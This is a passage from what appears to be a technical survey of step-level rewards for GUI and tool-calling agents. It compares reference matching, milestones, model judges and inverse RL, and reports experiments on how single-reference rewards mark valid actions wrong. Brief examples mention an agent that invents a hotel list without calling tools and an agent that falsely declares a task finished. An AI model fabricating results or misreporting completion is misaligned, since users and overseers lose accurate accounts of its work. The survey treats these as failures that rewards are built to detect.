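$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's calls match the reference calls, $R_{\text{state}}$ compares the final databases, and $P_{\text{length}}$, weighted by $\gamma$, penalizes sequences that are too long.

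They keep both checks because they consider each inadequate alone. Matching rejects valid sequences that run independent searches in a different order or differ in an unimportant argument, such as the maximum number of results. Checking the final state misses actions that only read information. Searching for hotels changes nothing in the database, so an agent that made no calls and invented a list would pass this check.

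The combination works better for some tasks than others. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, there is no length penalty, and $R_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of reference calls that the agent makes. The reference searches for hotels, opens one hotel's details and books it. An agent that finds the hotel in the user's old email and books it correctly matches one call in three, so it gets 0.67. An agent that makes the first two reference calls and then books the wrong dates gets 0.33. The correct alternative scores higher than the mistake, but lower than the 1.0 an agent gets for following the reference.

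If the user only wants information, though, an agent that finds it with different tools matches no calls and leaves the database unchanged. It scores 0.5, the same as the agent that did nothing and made up an answer. Adding TIER's answer check would distinguish the two.

Xu and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and got the best score on the Berkeley leaderboard, 41.4%, by weighting the reference and the final state equally. Using either alone gave lower scores. They also made their references better than a single raw recording by generating several solutions to each task, choosing the best, removing its redundant calls, and marking the arguments whose values didn't matter.

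The method requires a reference for every task, as well as software with a database that the trainer can inspect and reset. Xu and colleagues had language models build that software from online documentation, with one agent writing the code and another testing it. The agents produced 85 environments with 842 tools, which suggests that executable practice environments for tool-calling agents are becoming easier to build. Real applications with graphical interfaces are harder to reproduce.

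### Milestones from the agent's own successes

A check at the end of a long task leaves most steps without feedback of their own. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, a method that adds intermediate goals taken from the agent's successes instead of a person's recording. When the agent completes a task during training, a language model turns the attempt into a short list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If a later success takes a better route, the model rewrites the list.

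To score a new attempt, a text encoder compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent has reached that milestone and the program moves on to the one after it. What happens next depends on the result of the attempt:

- In a successful attempt, only the steps that reached a milestone get extra credit. This is meant to avoid reinforcing redundant steps.
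- In a failed attempt, every step gets $k/K$, where $k$ is the number of milestones reached out of $K$, and the steps that reached them get a bonus.

This credit is added to an ordinary reward for task success, and its weight shrinks as training goes on.

The fixed order brings back the problem with the hotel filters. Suppose the first success ticked breakfast, pool and cancellation, and these became the three milestones, in that order. An agent that ticks pool, breakfast and cancellation reaches only one of them, assuming the encoder can tell the filters apart. Pool comes too early to count, breakfast counts, and cancellation doesn't count because the next milestone is still pool. If the agent completes the task, it still gets the reward for success and loses only the extra credit. If it makes a mistake later and fails, its steps get a base score of 1/3 instead of 1. Updating the milestones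 doesn't help, because no order is better than the others.

The base score also doesn't distinguish helpful actions from harmful ones within a failed attempt. An action that ruins an attempt after two of three milestones gets the same 2/3 as the steps that made progress.

Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, in live Android apps. The table shows success on AndroidWorld.

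| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Task outcome | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

For the 7B model, ADMIRE's lead over the outcome reward is five tasks out of 116, about as large as the differences *AndroidFlux* found between repeated runs of some models. The result is more convincing because ADMIRE came first at both model sizes and also did better on MobileMiniWob++, a second benchmark made up of small interface tasks. On that benchmark, the outcome reward lowered the 7B model's score from 57.6% to 51.1%, while ADMIRE raised it to 61.1%. On AndroidWorld's hard tasks, the success rate was 19.0% with ADMIRE and 9.5% with the outcome reward, but that is a difference of only two tasks (four versus two).

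ADMIRE needs live software, a success check and at least one success on a task before it can produce milestones for that task, so it doesn't help with tasks the agent never completes.

### Grouping steps by what the agent was trying to do

Shang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, point out that milestones can give too little credit to valid routes that don't follow them. Their method takes its subgoals from the attempt it is scoring. A vision-language model reads the agent's explanations and divides the finished attempt into consecutive groups of steps, each with one subgoal. If an agent ticks the pool box first, that step goes into a group called something like "apply the filters", whatever order the agent applied them in.

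The model then judges each action in the light of the later steps in its group. It gives one label for execution (completed, partial, failed or uncertain) and another for the action's contribution to the subgoal. A fixed table converts the pair into a score. For an action that worked as intended, the scores are 1.0 for a milestone, 0.8 for a useful and efficient action, 0.6 for a useful but inefficient one, 0.4 for exploration, 0.2 for a redundant action and 0 for a harmful one. The model scores each group on the same scale and revises these scores after seeing all the groups. The reward for an action is

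$$r_t = r_t^{\text{action}}\left[0.1 + 0.9\, r^{\text{group}}\right].$$

Suppose the agent ticks the pool box, waits for a second and then ticks the other two boxes, and the group scores 0.8. Each tick that the model rates as useful and efficient gets $0.8 \times 0.82 = 0.66$, regardless of which filter the tick applies. The wait gets 0.16. Unlike a success rate, this method can distinguish a harmless wasted step from a useful one. It can also give credit within a failed attempt. One agent never switched on Chrome's Do Not Track setting, but its early steps into the privacy settings still counted as useful, and its false declaration that it had finished scored 0.

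The labels are now a model's judgments of observed outcomes, so the method depends on a capable judge. On CUARewardBench, a set of desktop steps that people have labelled good or bad, the judge matched the human label 81.2% of the time when steps were grouped by subgoal. It correctly labelled 88.5% of the good steps and 73.2% of the bad ones. The same 27B model reached at most 70.8% with the benchmark's two standard prompts. Dividing the attempts into fixed blocks of five screenshots gave 73.4%, and treating each attempt as one group gave 75.4%, so grouping by subgoal appears to help.

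For training, Shang and colleagues add the step rewards to the ordinary GRPO advantage for task success. With $\hat A^{\text{out}}$ for the attempt's outcome and $\hat A_t^{\text{pr}}$ for the normalized step reward, the total is

$$A_t = \hat A^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,\hat A_t^{\text{pr}}.$$

They tested a 7B agent on 140 OSWorld tasks in Chrome and two LibreOffice applications. Averaged over three evaluations, success was 22.6% before training, 30.4% with the outcome reward alone and 34.5% with the step rewards added. SeekJudge, another model-based step reward, reached 31.4%. The trained agents' scores had standard deviations of 5 to 6 points across the three evaluations. Each agent's evaluations used the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. On the 65 tasks kept out of training, the averages were 9.2% and 6.2%, a difference of two tasks.

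Judging each attempt took about 70,000 tokens. Judging in the background slowed the collection of new attempts only slightly, from 92.3 to 87.9 an hour.

### Predicting the effect of an action

All the methods so far run the software before they score a step. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses live websites only to collect states, and scores proposed actions without executing them. The agent attempts tasks, and the trainer saves the screens it reaches. At each saved screen, the agent proposes several actions, and a vision-language model grades each one as correct or incorrect. The grader receives the task, the earlier actions and the current screen with a mark where the proposed click would land, but not the screen that would follow. Its instructions call for a "mental rollout", in which it predicts the result of the action before grading it.

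The reward is therefore a forecast. If the pool checkbox looks normal but clicking it opens an advertisement, the grader would probably miss the problem, while continuing the task from that step would reveal it. But the grader lets the trainer score many actions without waiting for pages to load or causing unwanted purchases. Because the grader doesn't need a reference action or a success check, it can also score the agent's attempts to recover from its own mistakes, including in states where a matching reward can't be used because nobody knows a correct action.

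The grader's instructions require it to reject an action that hits the wrong target, assumes something not on the screen, repeats earlier work, makes no progress or has a strictly better alternative. In the hotel search, a good grader should accept all three filters, since none is better than the others. But it could reject selecting a file and pressing Enter because double-clicking is quicker. The standard is therefore narrower than the valid action set, which includes slower routes.

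GRPO penalizes an action heavily when the grader makes an occasional mistake and wrongly rejects it. In the earlier example of eight first clicks, seven were on filters and one closed the browser. If the grader wrongly rejects one pool click and is right about the rest, that click gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as closing the browser. Requiring an exact match with the breakfast click would have given it only −0.77. The grader can still do less harm overall than exact matching if it rarely makes such mistakes and doesn't keep rejecting the same kind of action.

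He and colleagues argue that training averages out much of this noise over many states and samples, whereas each grading mistake directly affects an agent that uses the grader to choose its next action. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as scoring keyboard shortcuts too low. In their experiments, training with the grader beat training with a reward for matching the demonstration in most comparisons.

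### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, can be used when a developer has good demonstrations but no answer key, success check or trusted judge. It tries to infer what the demonstrations have in common that the agent's behaviour lacks. It is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward that scores the expert's behaviour above the agent's.

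The agent attempts tasks in the environment, and the trainer collects its steps alongside the expert's. A PRM then learns to tell the two apart. It does this through the difference

$$d = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action that the current agent would take there. Since $Q$ stands for all the reward from a step onward, subtracting the value of what follows leaves the reward for the step itself. Training pushes $d$ up on the expert's steps and down on the agent's by minimizing

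$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log\sigma(d)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\left[\log(1-\sigma(d))\right],$$

where $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but that would push $d$ up for the agent's steps as well.) Reinforcement learning then makes the agent prefer actions with a high $Q$, and the cycle repeats with fresh attempts.

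On ALFWorld, the expert was an 8B model that completed 91.0% of the unfamiliar tasks. A 3B model fine-tuned on 10,000 of the expert's demonstrations completed 63.4%. InversePRM used the same demonstrations and reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. AgentPRM, with a success check and 70,000 runs but no demonstrations, reached 73.9% after its first round. Choudhury attributes the advantage over fine-tuning to practice in the environment, where the agent can learn to recover after leaving the expert's route.

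These results show that InversePRM can get much more out of demonstrations than fine-tuning does, but it doesn't reward all correct routes equally. If every expert ticks breakfast first, ticking pool first reliably distinguishes the agent from the experts, and the PRM learns to give that step a lower reward. The step should still score higher than closing the browser, because the agent can still reach the same list of hotels as the experts and collect reward for the steps that follow. How much higher depends on whether the PRM treats the list as the same state, since Choudhury's definition of a state includes the whole history of actions. If the experts tick the boxes in different orders, the order no longer distinguishes the agent from them, and the penalty disappears.

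## How often a correct step is marked wrong

Most of these methods take more work than comparing an action with a recording, so their value depends on how often the comparison is wrong. A flawless agent matched only 61% of the steps in the hotel search, but that was an invented task. Measuring the error rate on real recordings is harder because someone has to judge whether each mismatched action would have helped.

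### When people judged the attempts

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 715,142 recorded phone tasks, included an early check of step matching. Its rule for taps was generous, with a tolerance of 14% of the screen distance, and Hu, Xiong and colleagues later used the same rule to label data for their process reward model. Two scrolls matched if both were vertical or both were horizontal.

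Rawles and colleagues then had people judge live attempts on four test sets, averaging 86.5 attempts each, by their best agent, a small model trained to imitate the recordings. People passed an attempt only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal, while the automatic rule required every action to match the recording. People typically passed more attempts, and the researchers concluded that the automatic score is a lower bound on the true one.

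Their explanation is that tasks have several valid actions. For example, an agent can go back with the phone's back button or the arrow inside an app. The two are often at opposite ends of the screen, so no sensible distance tolerance would accept both.

The gap between the two scores tends to understate false negatives for two reasons. Some wrong taps pass because the tolerance is generous, which raises the automatic score. Under the human rule, an agent fails if it makes a mistake and then recovers, which lowers the human score. The gap is also imprecise because the samples are small. A success rate near 50% in 86 attempts has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

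### What experts accept

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, looked at individual steps. They collected answers that agents had given on recorded phone tasks and reviewed the ones that automatic matching had marked wrong. Some turned out to be correct, and these fell into four groups:

| What differed | Example of a recorded action | Example of an action the experts accepted |
|---|---|---|
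| System command or on-screen button | Use the system's back command | Tap the back arrow in the app |
| Way of entering something | Type a whole search query | Tap the same query in the list of suggestions |
| Spot on the same item | Tap the text of a list item | Tap the icon next to the text |
| Choice among several right answers | Pick one option that fits the request | Pick another option that fits |

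A matching program with larger target boxes and a list of equivalent commands could handle most of the first three groups. In the last group, someone has to judge whether the other option fits. None of the groups covers independent steps done in a different order, perhaps because that is harder to recognize from a single step.

The experts saw only the task, the history and the current screen, which was all the agent could see. They therefore judged whether an action was reasonable at that point, not whether it would have worked. For example, tapping a button can be reasonable even if the button turns out to be broken. A study that executed the actions instead could get a different error rate from the same mismatches.

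Jin and colleagues deliberately kept these cases in their benchmark to catch model judges that only compare an answer with the reference. The frequency of these cases in the benchmark is therefore not an estimate of how often matching goes wrong in ordinary data.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

How often matching is wrong can mean the share of states that have several valid actions, the share of mismatched actions that are valid, or the share of whole attempts that are correct but fail the check. These shares can be very different for the same task.

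Suppose the hotel search with three filters also has four steps with no alternative. Two of the seven states on the demonstrator's route (29%) then have more than one valid action. Suppose also that an agent is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, and otherwise picks at random from the filters it still needs. The first two results below are for the demonstrator's states, and the last is for the agent's own route.

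| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps that match | Mismatches that are valid | Attempts that are correct but don't match throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 28% | 7% |
| 20% | 67% | 40% | 17% |
| 10% | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2% | 82% | 89% | 72% |

The recording and the 29% are the same in every row, but the meaning of a mismatch changes completely. If $e$ is the chance of a mistake and $\eta$ the chance of a valid action other than the recorded one, the share of mismatches that are valid is

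$$\frac{\eta}{\eta + e}.$$

As the agent improves, $e$ shrinks towards zero while $\eta$ stays about the same or rises slightly. Mismatches that were mostly real mistakes when the agent was weak become mostly correct steps, so the same labels become less reliable.

This assumes that the agent doesn't also learn the demonstrator's habits. Training on matches teaches those habits, so it can reduce $\eta$ too. If it cuts mistakes from 10% to 5% and valid alternatives from 15% to 5%, the share of mismatches that are valid falls from 60% to 50%. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they scale penalties in GUI-Libra, that a mismatch is more likely to be a mistake when the agent usually matches the demonstration. The share of mismatches that are valid should rise most clearly in agents that improve through other training, such as training on task success.

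Scoring without a demonstration can also fail whole attempts unfairly. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a human audit of OSWorld's success scripts that found such cases.

### Limits from published match rates

An agent's match rate alone sets an upper limit on how often its correct steps are marked wrong, because those steps are only some of its mismatches, or at most all of them. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wide range of open models on five sets of recorded phone tasks. The table shows the highest match rate on each set and the upper limit it implies for that model.

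| Recordings | Highest match rate | Most steps that could be valid mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, with an instruction for each step | 95% | 5% |
| AndroidControl, with only the overall goal | 79% | 21% |
| GUI Odyssey | 75% | 25% |
| AiTZ | 76% | 24% |
| CAGUI | 91% | 9% |
| HyperTrack | 78% | 22% |

A model that matches less often could take valid alternatives more often, so these figures aren't upper limits for agents in general. The 91% on CAGUI came from AgentCPM-GUI-8B, and no other model passed 75%. The same model matched only 54% of steps on HyperTrack, although both sets consist of tasks in Chinese apps. A very high match rate probably depends partly on how familiar the model is with that set of recordings.

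The two AndroidControl results come from the same model, UI-TARS-72B. Telling the model what to do at each step cut its mismatches from 21% to 5%. The instruction prevents both planning mistakes and the choice of another good route, so the 16-point difference can't be attributed to either effect alone.

Another experiment by Qu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many mismatches are plain slips. They took 10,000 actions by GUI-Owl-7B, each with the model's written reasoning. Three other models read the reasoning and predicted what action should follow, and the researchers compared the majority prediction with the action GUI-Owl-7B took.

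| | Action fits the reasoning | Action doesn't fit the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the recording | 5,531 | 456 |
| Doesn't match the recording | 1,976 | 2,037 |

In 51% of GUI-Owl-7B's mismatches with the demonstration, the action didn't fit the model's own reasoning. In a sample of actions that didn't fit the reasoning, most were of the wrong type, such as a scroll instead of a click. If nearly all such actions are mistakes, at most about half of GUI-Owl-7B's mismatches are valid. The true share could be much lower, because an action that fits the reasoning is also wrong when the reasoning is bad.

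This ceiling is approximate. Of the actions that didn't fit the reasoning, 18% still matched the recording, so such actions aren't always mistakes. The consistency check was also right only 90% of the time on 648 hand-picked examples. But the ceiling is one of the few results about mismatches as a group, and it suggests that for a 7B model a mismatch is still substantial evidence of a mistake.

Letting a model reason before acting makes the ambiguity worse. On GUI Odyssey, one version of MiMo-VL-7B matched 70% of steps without reasoning and 57% with it. Across the models that Qu and colleagues sampled repeatedly, reasoning lowered the match rate for a single attempt but raised the chance of at least one match in eight attempts. They take this to mean that reasoning opens up more workable routes. But reasoning could also just make the models less consistent, and comparing their steps with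 a single reference action can't show which explanation is right.

Some mismatches occur because the history in the prompt is unfamiliar to the model, not because the model chose a different route. Keeping a model's own matching actions and reasoning in its history, as UI-S1 does in training, raised the average match rate by up to 3.7 points.

### One model with three different match rates

The way researchers set up the comparison can matter more than any of this. Three groups tested the same two models on AndroidControl and got these match rates:

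| Evaluation | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, goal only | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, step instructions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, goal only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 69% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Jin and colleagues | 54% | 67% | 47% | 61% |
| Yang and colleagues | 45% | 49% | 47% | 68% |

When given step instructions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B was marked wrong 7% of the time in one evaluation and 51% in another, though its abilities were presumably the same in both. The evaluations used different steps, prompts and matching rules, so we can't tell how many of the extra mismatches were valid actions and how many were answers in a form the checker didn't expect.

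One difference is that Qu and colleagues left out the steps in which the demonstrator opened an app and didn't count predictions that had no equivalent among the recorded action types. Opening an app by command instead of tapping its icon is one of the valid mismatches that Jin and colleagues describe, so excluding those steps removes a known source of false negatives. Yang and colleagues used a much smaller sample of 398 steps, with corrected labels.

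Tolerances also vary, sometimes within one paper. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (October 2026) still compares each action with a single annotated one. It counts a click as well placed if it lands within 14% of the screen's width of the recorded point, but counts the step as successful only if the click is inside the target's box. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, the 14% rule allows a miss of 151 pixels in any direction, which is twice the distance *MAGA* allows and covers four times the area.

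### AgentNetBench and several references per step

*OpenCUA* tries to keep its offline test, AgentNetBench, from marking correct steps wrong. The researchers chose 100 recorded tasks to represent different kinds of work on Windows and macOS. By hand, they clarified the goals, cut redundant actions, and listed several valid options for the steps. A click passes if it lands in the target's box. Typed text can differ slightly from the reference, but keyboard shortcuts must match one of the options exactly.

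In live desktop tests, one of the OpenCUA models sometimes reopened a closed browser tab by pressing Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes used the history menu, which takes several steps. The researchers also note that annotators don't always know the fastest method, so an expert agent could lose marks for using a faster one than the annotator did.

Five models have scores on both AgentNetBench and the live benchmark OSWorld-Verified:

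| Model | Steps correct on AgentNetBench | Tasks completed on OSWorld-Verified, 15-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |

The order is nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.9. This is encouraging, but five models are very few, and any reasonable test would separate the top three from the bottom two. Only OpenCUA-7B and OpenAI CUA swap places. OpenCUA-7B was trained on other recordings from the collection that supplied the test, and the researchers say that the similar tasks and action format help their models' scores. Listing several options reduces the penalty for taking another route but doesn't remove the advantage of training on similar recordings.

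These results also don't show how much the extra options improved the ranking. Scoring the same answers twice, once against the original recorded action alone and once against the full list, would be a simple way to find out. The difference between the two scores would be the share of steps on which the single reference rejected a listed valid action.

### When the recording is wrong

Matching a demonstration can also reward a mistake if the recorded action is wrong. Yang and colleagues estimate that this is true of roughly 20% of AndroidControl's labels. They corrected the labels in their test sample. For training, they had a model draw a box around the element each action was meant to hit, and dropped the step if the recorded click fell outside it.

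Wrong references may do more damage by rejecting correct actions than by rewarding bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 steps have a wrong reference, and the agent acts correctly on 16 of those 20 and repeats the recorded mistake on one. It gets one undeserved reward, but 16 of its 19 mismatches on those steps are correct actions.

The balance changes if the agent has learned the same mistakes. UI-TARS-72B matched 95% of the AndroidControl steps in Qu and colleagues' test when given step instructions. If 20% of those references were wrong, the model must have repeated the recorded mistake on at least 15 of every 100 steps. It might have learned to do so from similar recordings. More likely, the steps they scored contained fewer errors, especially since they had left out steps that open an app. Either way, the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to every version of the dataset.

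OpenCUA stopped requiring annotators to produce flawless recordings, because mistakes can help teach a model to recover. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the screens before and after each action and flag steps that were wrong or redundant. Training excluded the flagged actions as targets but kept the later steps, where the model could learn to notice and correct the mistake.

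## What single-reference rewards cost in training

A reward that often marks correct steps wrong doesn't always produce a worse agent. The errors can average out if they vary between recordings, and an agent that learns only one good route can still complete the task. To measure the harm, researchers have to change the reward, keep the rest of training as similar as possible, and compare the resulting agents. Five experiments from 2026 come close to this. Their results range from no measurable harm to an agent that performed worse than before training.

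### Rejecting attempts that take another route

*How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the simplest comparison. The researchers trained two versions of a 4B model in MobileGym, a set of simulated phone apps. One version earned a reward for any attempt that reached the goal. The other earned a reward only if the attempt also followed a reference route, with the same operations on the same targets in the same order. Both versions trained on the same apps and tasks and were free to take any route. The final test accepted every route.

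| Reward in training | Successes in 465 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 180 | 38.7% |
| Reference route only | 191 | 41.1% |
| Any route to the goal | 240 | 51.6% |

Requiring the reference route removed 49 of the 60 successes that training could have added. With the unrestricted reward, the success rate had a standard deviation of about one point across three random seeds, so the 10.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

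One group of eight attempts to delete an alarm shows what went wrong. Six attempts deleted it from the alarm's edit screen, one used a long press, and one failed. All seven successes took three actions, but only the long press matched the reference. These are the advantages under each reward:

| Attempt | Number | Any route | Reference route only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long press (reference) | 1 | +0.354 | +2.475 |
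| Edit screen | 6 | +0.354 | −0.354 |
| Failure | 1 | −2.475 | −0.354 |

The restricted reward made the six other successes less likely. It also cut the penalty for the real failure to a seventh of its size.

Rejecting correct attempts isn't always this harmful. In a task about driving costs, six of eight attempts succeeded by clicking a field and then typing, but the reference action was to type without clicking first. All eight attempts therefore scored zero, and the model learned nothing from them. In a weather task, the restricted reward rejected all eight attempts even though they were correct. This did no harm, because the model wouldn't have learned anything from eight equal successes either. So the harm from a false negative depends on the other attempts in its group.

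The driving-cost task also suggests that some of the 10.5 points came from an overly strict matching program, since an extra click in a text field is hardly a different route. The experiment is also harsher than a step reward, because an agent that makes even one valid departure from the reference loses its reward for the whole attempt.

Accepting every successful route has a drawback too. When Wang and colleagues removed app features that the tasks didn't need, the success rate rose further, from 51.6% to 56.1%. They traced the difference to long detours. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, so a success with twelve actions has four times as much influence on training as one with three. A reference route would discourage such detours, but in this experiment requiring one did much more harm than the detours did.

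### LiteGUI with one reference or several

LiteGUI tests the same question with step rewards. Wu and colleagues first trained a 2B model by distillation. The model proposed actions at recorded states, and a 32B teacher, shown the checked action closest to each proposal, scored the model's output token by token. They then trained the model further with GRPO, basing the step rewards on either one reference action per state or the set of checked actions. Some versions also had a planning reward, based on another model's judgment of the agent's list of subtasks. The scores are averages of five runs.

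| Training | OSWorld | Lite-Bench | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 11.56% | 55.88% | 42.50% |
| GRPO, one reference | 6.56% | 52.94% | 42.37% |
| GRPO, set of actions | 11.84% | 60.58% | 42.69% |
| GRPO, one reference and planning | 8.13% | 59.20% | 42.50% |
| GRPO, set of actions and planning | 13.24% | 63.13% | 43.13% |

The model had scored 6.04% on OSWorld before distillation, so GRPO with one reference undid about nine tenths of the improvement from distillation. Using the set instead gave a score 5.3 points higher, nearly all of it from avoiding that loss. It beat distillation alone by only 0.3 points, or about one of the 361 tasks. Adding the planning reward raised both scores by about 1.5 points and left a gap of 5.1 points.

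The single reference did less harm on Lite-Bench, a set of 160 live tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. With the planning reward, the single-reference model even beat the distilled one. These scores need some caution. An average over five runs of 160 tasks must be a multiple of 0.125%, but most of the listed scores aren't, so some runs may have used a different number of tasks. The choice of reward made almost no difference on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model has to find a named element in a screenshot. This is expected, because each question has one target and one step.

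The way LiteGUI gives partial credit may explain some of the damage. A click of the right type in the wrong place still scores about 0.67, while a keyboard shortcut scores 0 if the reference is a click. Take the task of creating a folder, where clicking a toolbar icon and pressing Ctrl+Shift+N are both correct, and suppose the reference is the icon. If the single-reference runs used the same matching formula, a group of eight could look like this:

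| Action | Number | Score, one reference | Advantage | Score, set | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the icon | 4 | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Press Ctrl+Shift+N | 3 | 0 | −1.26 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Click a distant wrong button | 1 | 0.67 | +0.18 | 0.67 | −2.65 |

Training with one reference makes the wrong click more likely and the correct shortcut less likely. An all-or-nothing match reward would at least have given both −1.

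The effect also depended on the starting model. When Wu and colleagues applied single-reference GRPO to a model they had fine-tuned on the recordings instead of distilling, success rose slightly, from 3.25% to 3.77% on OSWorld and from 37.96% to 42.65% on Lite-Bench. Fine-tuning had already taught this model to copy one recorded action per state, so it probably had fewer alternative actions to lose.

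Their measurements don't show whether the drop happened because the single-reference model lost alternative valid actions or because it simply made more mistakes. On 50 test states with several valid actions, the final model, trained with sets and planning, gave a valid action in 64% of its attempts, compared with 57% after distillation, and found as many different valid actions as before. But they didn't report these figures for the single-reference model.

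### PRO-CUA and references from the agent itself

In PRO-CUA's experiments, matching did much better. A 4B model attempted web tasks, and the states from its successful attempts were used for training. One version earned a reward for matching the action taken in the successful attempt. Two others trained on the same states, but a model graded each action they proposed. The table gives their success rates on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites.

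| Reward | WebVoyager success |
|---|---|
| No training | 27.5% |
| Matching | 34.7% |
| Grading by Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.6% |
| Grading by GPT-5-mini | 36.8% |

Rewarding matches produced more than three quarters of the improvement that the better grader did. The remaining gap of about two points could easily be noise. Each success rate would have a standard error of about 1.9 points even with all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and the researchers used fewer because they had to leave out several sites that block automated visitors.

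The single-reference reward probably does little harm partly because the references come from the agent's own successful attempts. Suppose an agent starts the hotel search with breakfast 50% of the time, pool 30% and free cancellation 20%, and succeeds equally often with each. The references will then start with these filters in the same proportions, so every filter sometimes earns a reward and the agent's favorite earns one most often. If the references came from a human who always starts with free cancellation, only the agent's least common choice would earn a reward.

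References taken from the agent's own successful attempts can include useless actions. Matching rewards the agent for repeating those actions, while a grader can reject them. Some of the graders' small advantage may therefore come from avoiding bad references rather than from accepting more alternatives.

GPT-5-mini was a much stricter grader than Qwen3-VL-4B, giving an average reward of about 0.5 compared with more than 0.7. If the actions they graded were of similar quality, the graders must have disagreed on at least a fifth of them, yet the trained agents' success rates differed by only 0.2 points. He and colleagues suggest that the stricter grader sometimes rejected valid exploratory actions. GRPO can tolerate this as long as better actions tend to score higher than worse ones in the same group.

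The full PRO-CUA method also trains on failed attempts in which the agent stopped and gave an answer, which matching can't use.

| Training | WebVoyager, 4B | WebVoyager, 8B | Mind2Web-Live, 4B | Mind2Web-Live, 8B | Online-Mind2Web, 4B | Online-Mind2Web, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 25.6% | 18.1% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 29.7% | 31.8% | 26.4% | 23.6% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
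| Matching | 34.7% | 33.8% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 43.2% | 34.7% | 30.6% | 28.8% | 28.2% |

On WebVoyager, the 4B model scored 7.7 points higher with PRO-CUA than with matching. Judging by the comparison on identical states, grading accounts for about two of those points. Most of the rest probably comes from the failed attempts. This is a drawback of needing a reference, but it is separate from the problem of marking correct actions wrong.

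The other results are less clear. On Online-Mind2Web, the 4B model trained by matching was slightly ahead (29.9% against 28.8%). The Mind2Web-Live scores are all consistent with a test of 72 tasks, which would make PRO-CUA's lead there only five tasks for the 4B model and four for the 8B model. Matching beat fine-tuning on successful attempts in five of the six comparisons, so it was still a useful reward.

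### Duplicated links on web pages

The clearest evidence that single-reference rewards do not harm training comes from single clicks. Web pages often contain several elements that do the same thing, such as a product's picture and its title, but a recording usually marks only one as correct. For *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a program click hundreds of points on each page of a code-hosting site and an online shop to find out what each click did. When three strong models clicked outside the marked box, 18% to 38% of those clicks still had the intended effect.

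The researchers then trained a 3B model on the code-hosting site with three rewards. The first gave credit only for the marked box, and the second gave credit for any element that the program had found to have the same effect. The third was the first with GUI-Libra's KL penalty and discount for mismatches added. Each result is an average over three training runs with the same data and settings.

| Reward | Code site, new layouts | Shop | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
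|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.4% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Marked box | 85.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Any equivalent element | 85.0% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| Marked box with GUI-Libra's changes | 84.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 86.7% |

The first two columns count any click with the right effect, and the other two count only clicks in the marked box. The three rewards gave nearly the same results on every test.

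Only 313 of the 1,589 training items had an equivalent element, so the rewards differed on about a fifth of the data. The reward errors also seem to have averaged out. On 96 test items where several elements fitted the instruction and did the same thing, every trained model always clicked one of them, but chose the marked copy only 27–29% of the time. The models hadn't learned which copy the annotation marked, so the penalties didn't push them consistently towards any one copy.

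The untrained model already got 92% of these items right, which also left little room for improvement. Both copies of a link lead to the same page, so the choice between them doesn't affect any later step.

Yuan and colleagues' results also show that a single training run can be misleading. On ScreenSpot-v2, accepting equivalent elements was significantly better with one random seed (p = 0.03) and significantly worse with another (p = 0.02).

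### TIER and the failure on long chains of calls

The largest gap is in tool calling. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same 8B model with three rewards and tested it on DepthBench, whose tasks need up to six calls. The outcome-only reward checks the format and the final answer, while the ToolRL reward compares the calls with a reference. The TIER reward checks the format, the tools' descriptions, whether the calls run, and the answer. The table's last column shows TIER without the check that the calls run. The task counts are inferred from the percentages.

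| Calls needed | Test tasks | Outcome only | ToolRL | TIER | TIER without execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 98.04% | 92.16% | 98.04% | 98.04% |
| 1 | 480 | 94.38% | 90.00% | 99.38% | 95.21% |
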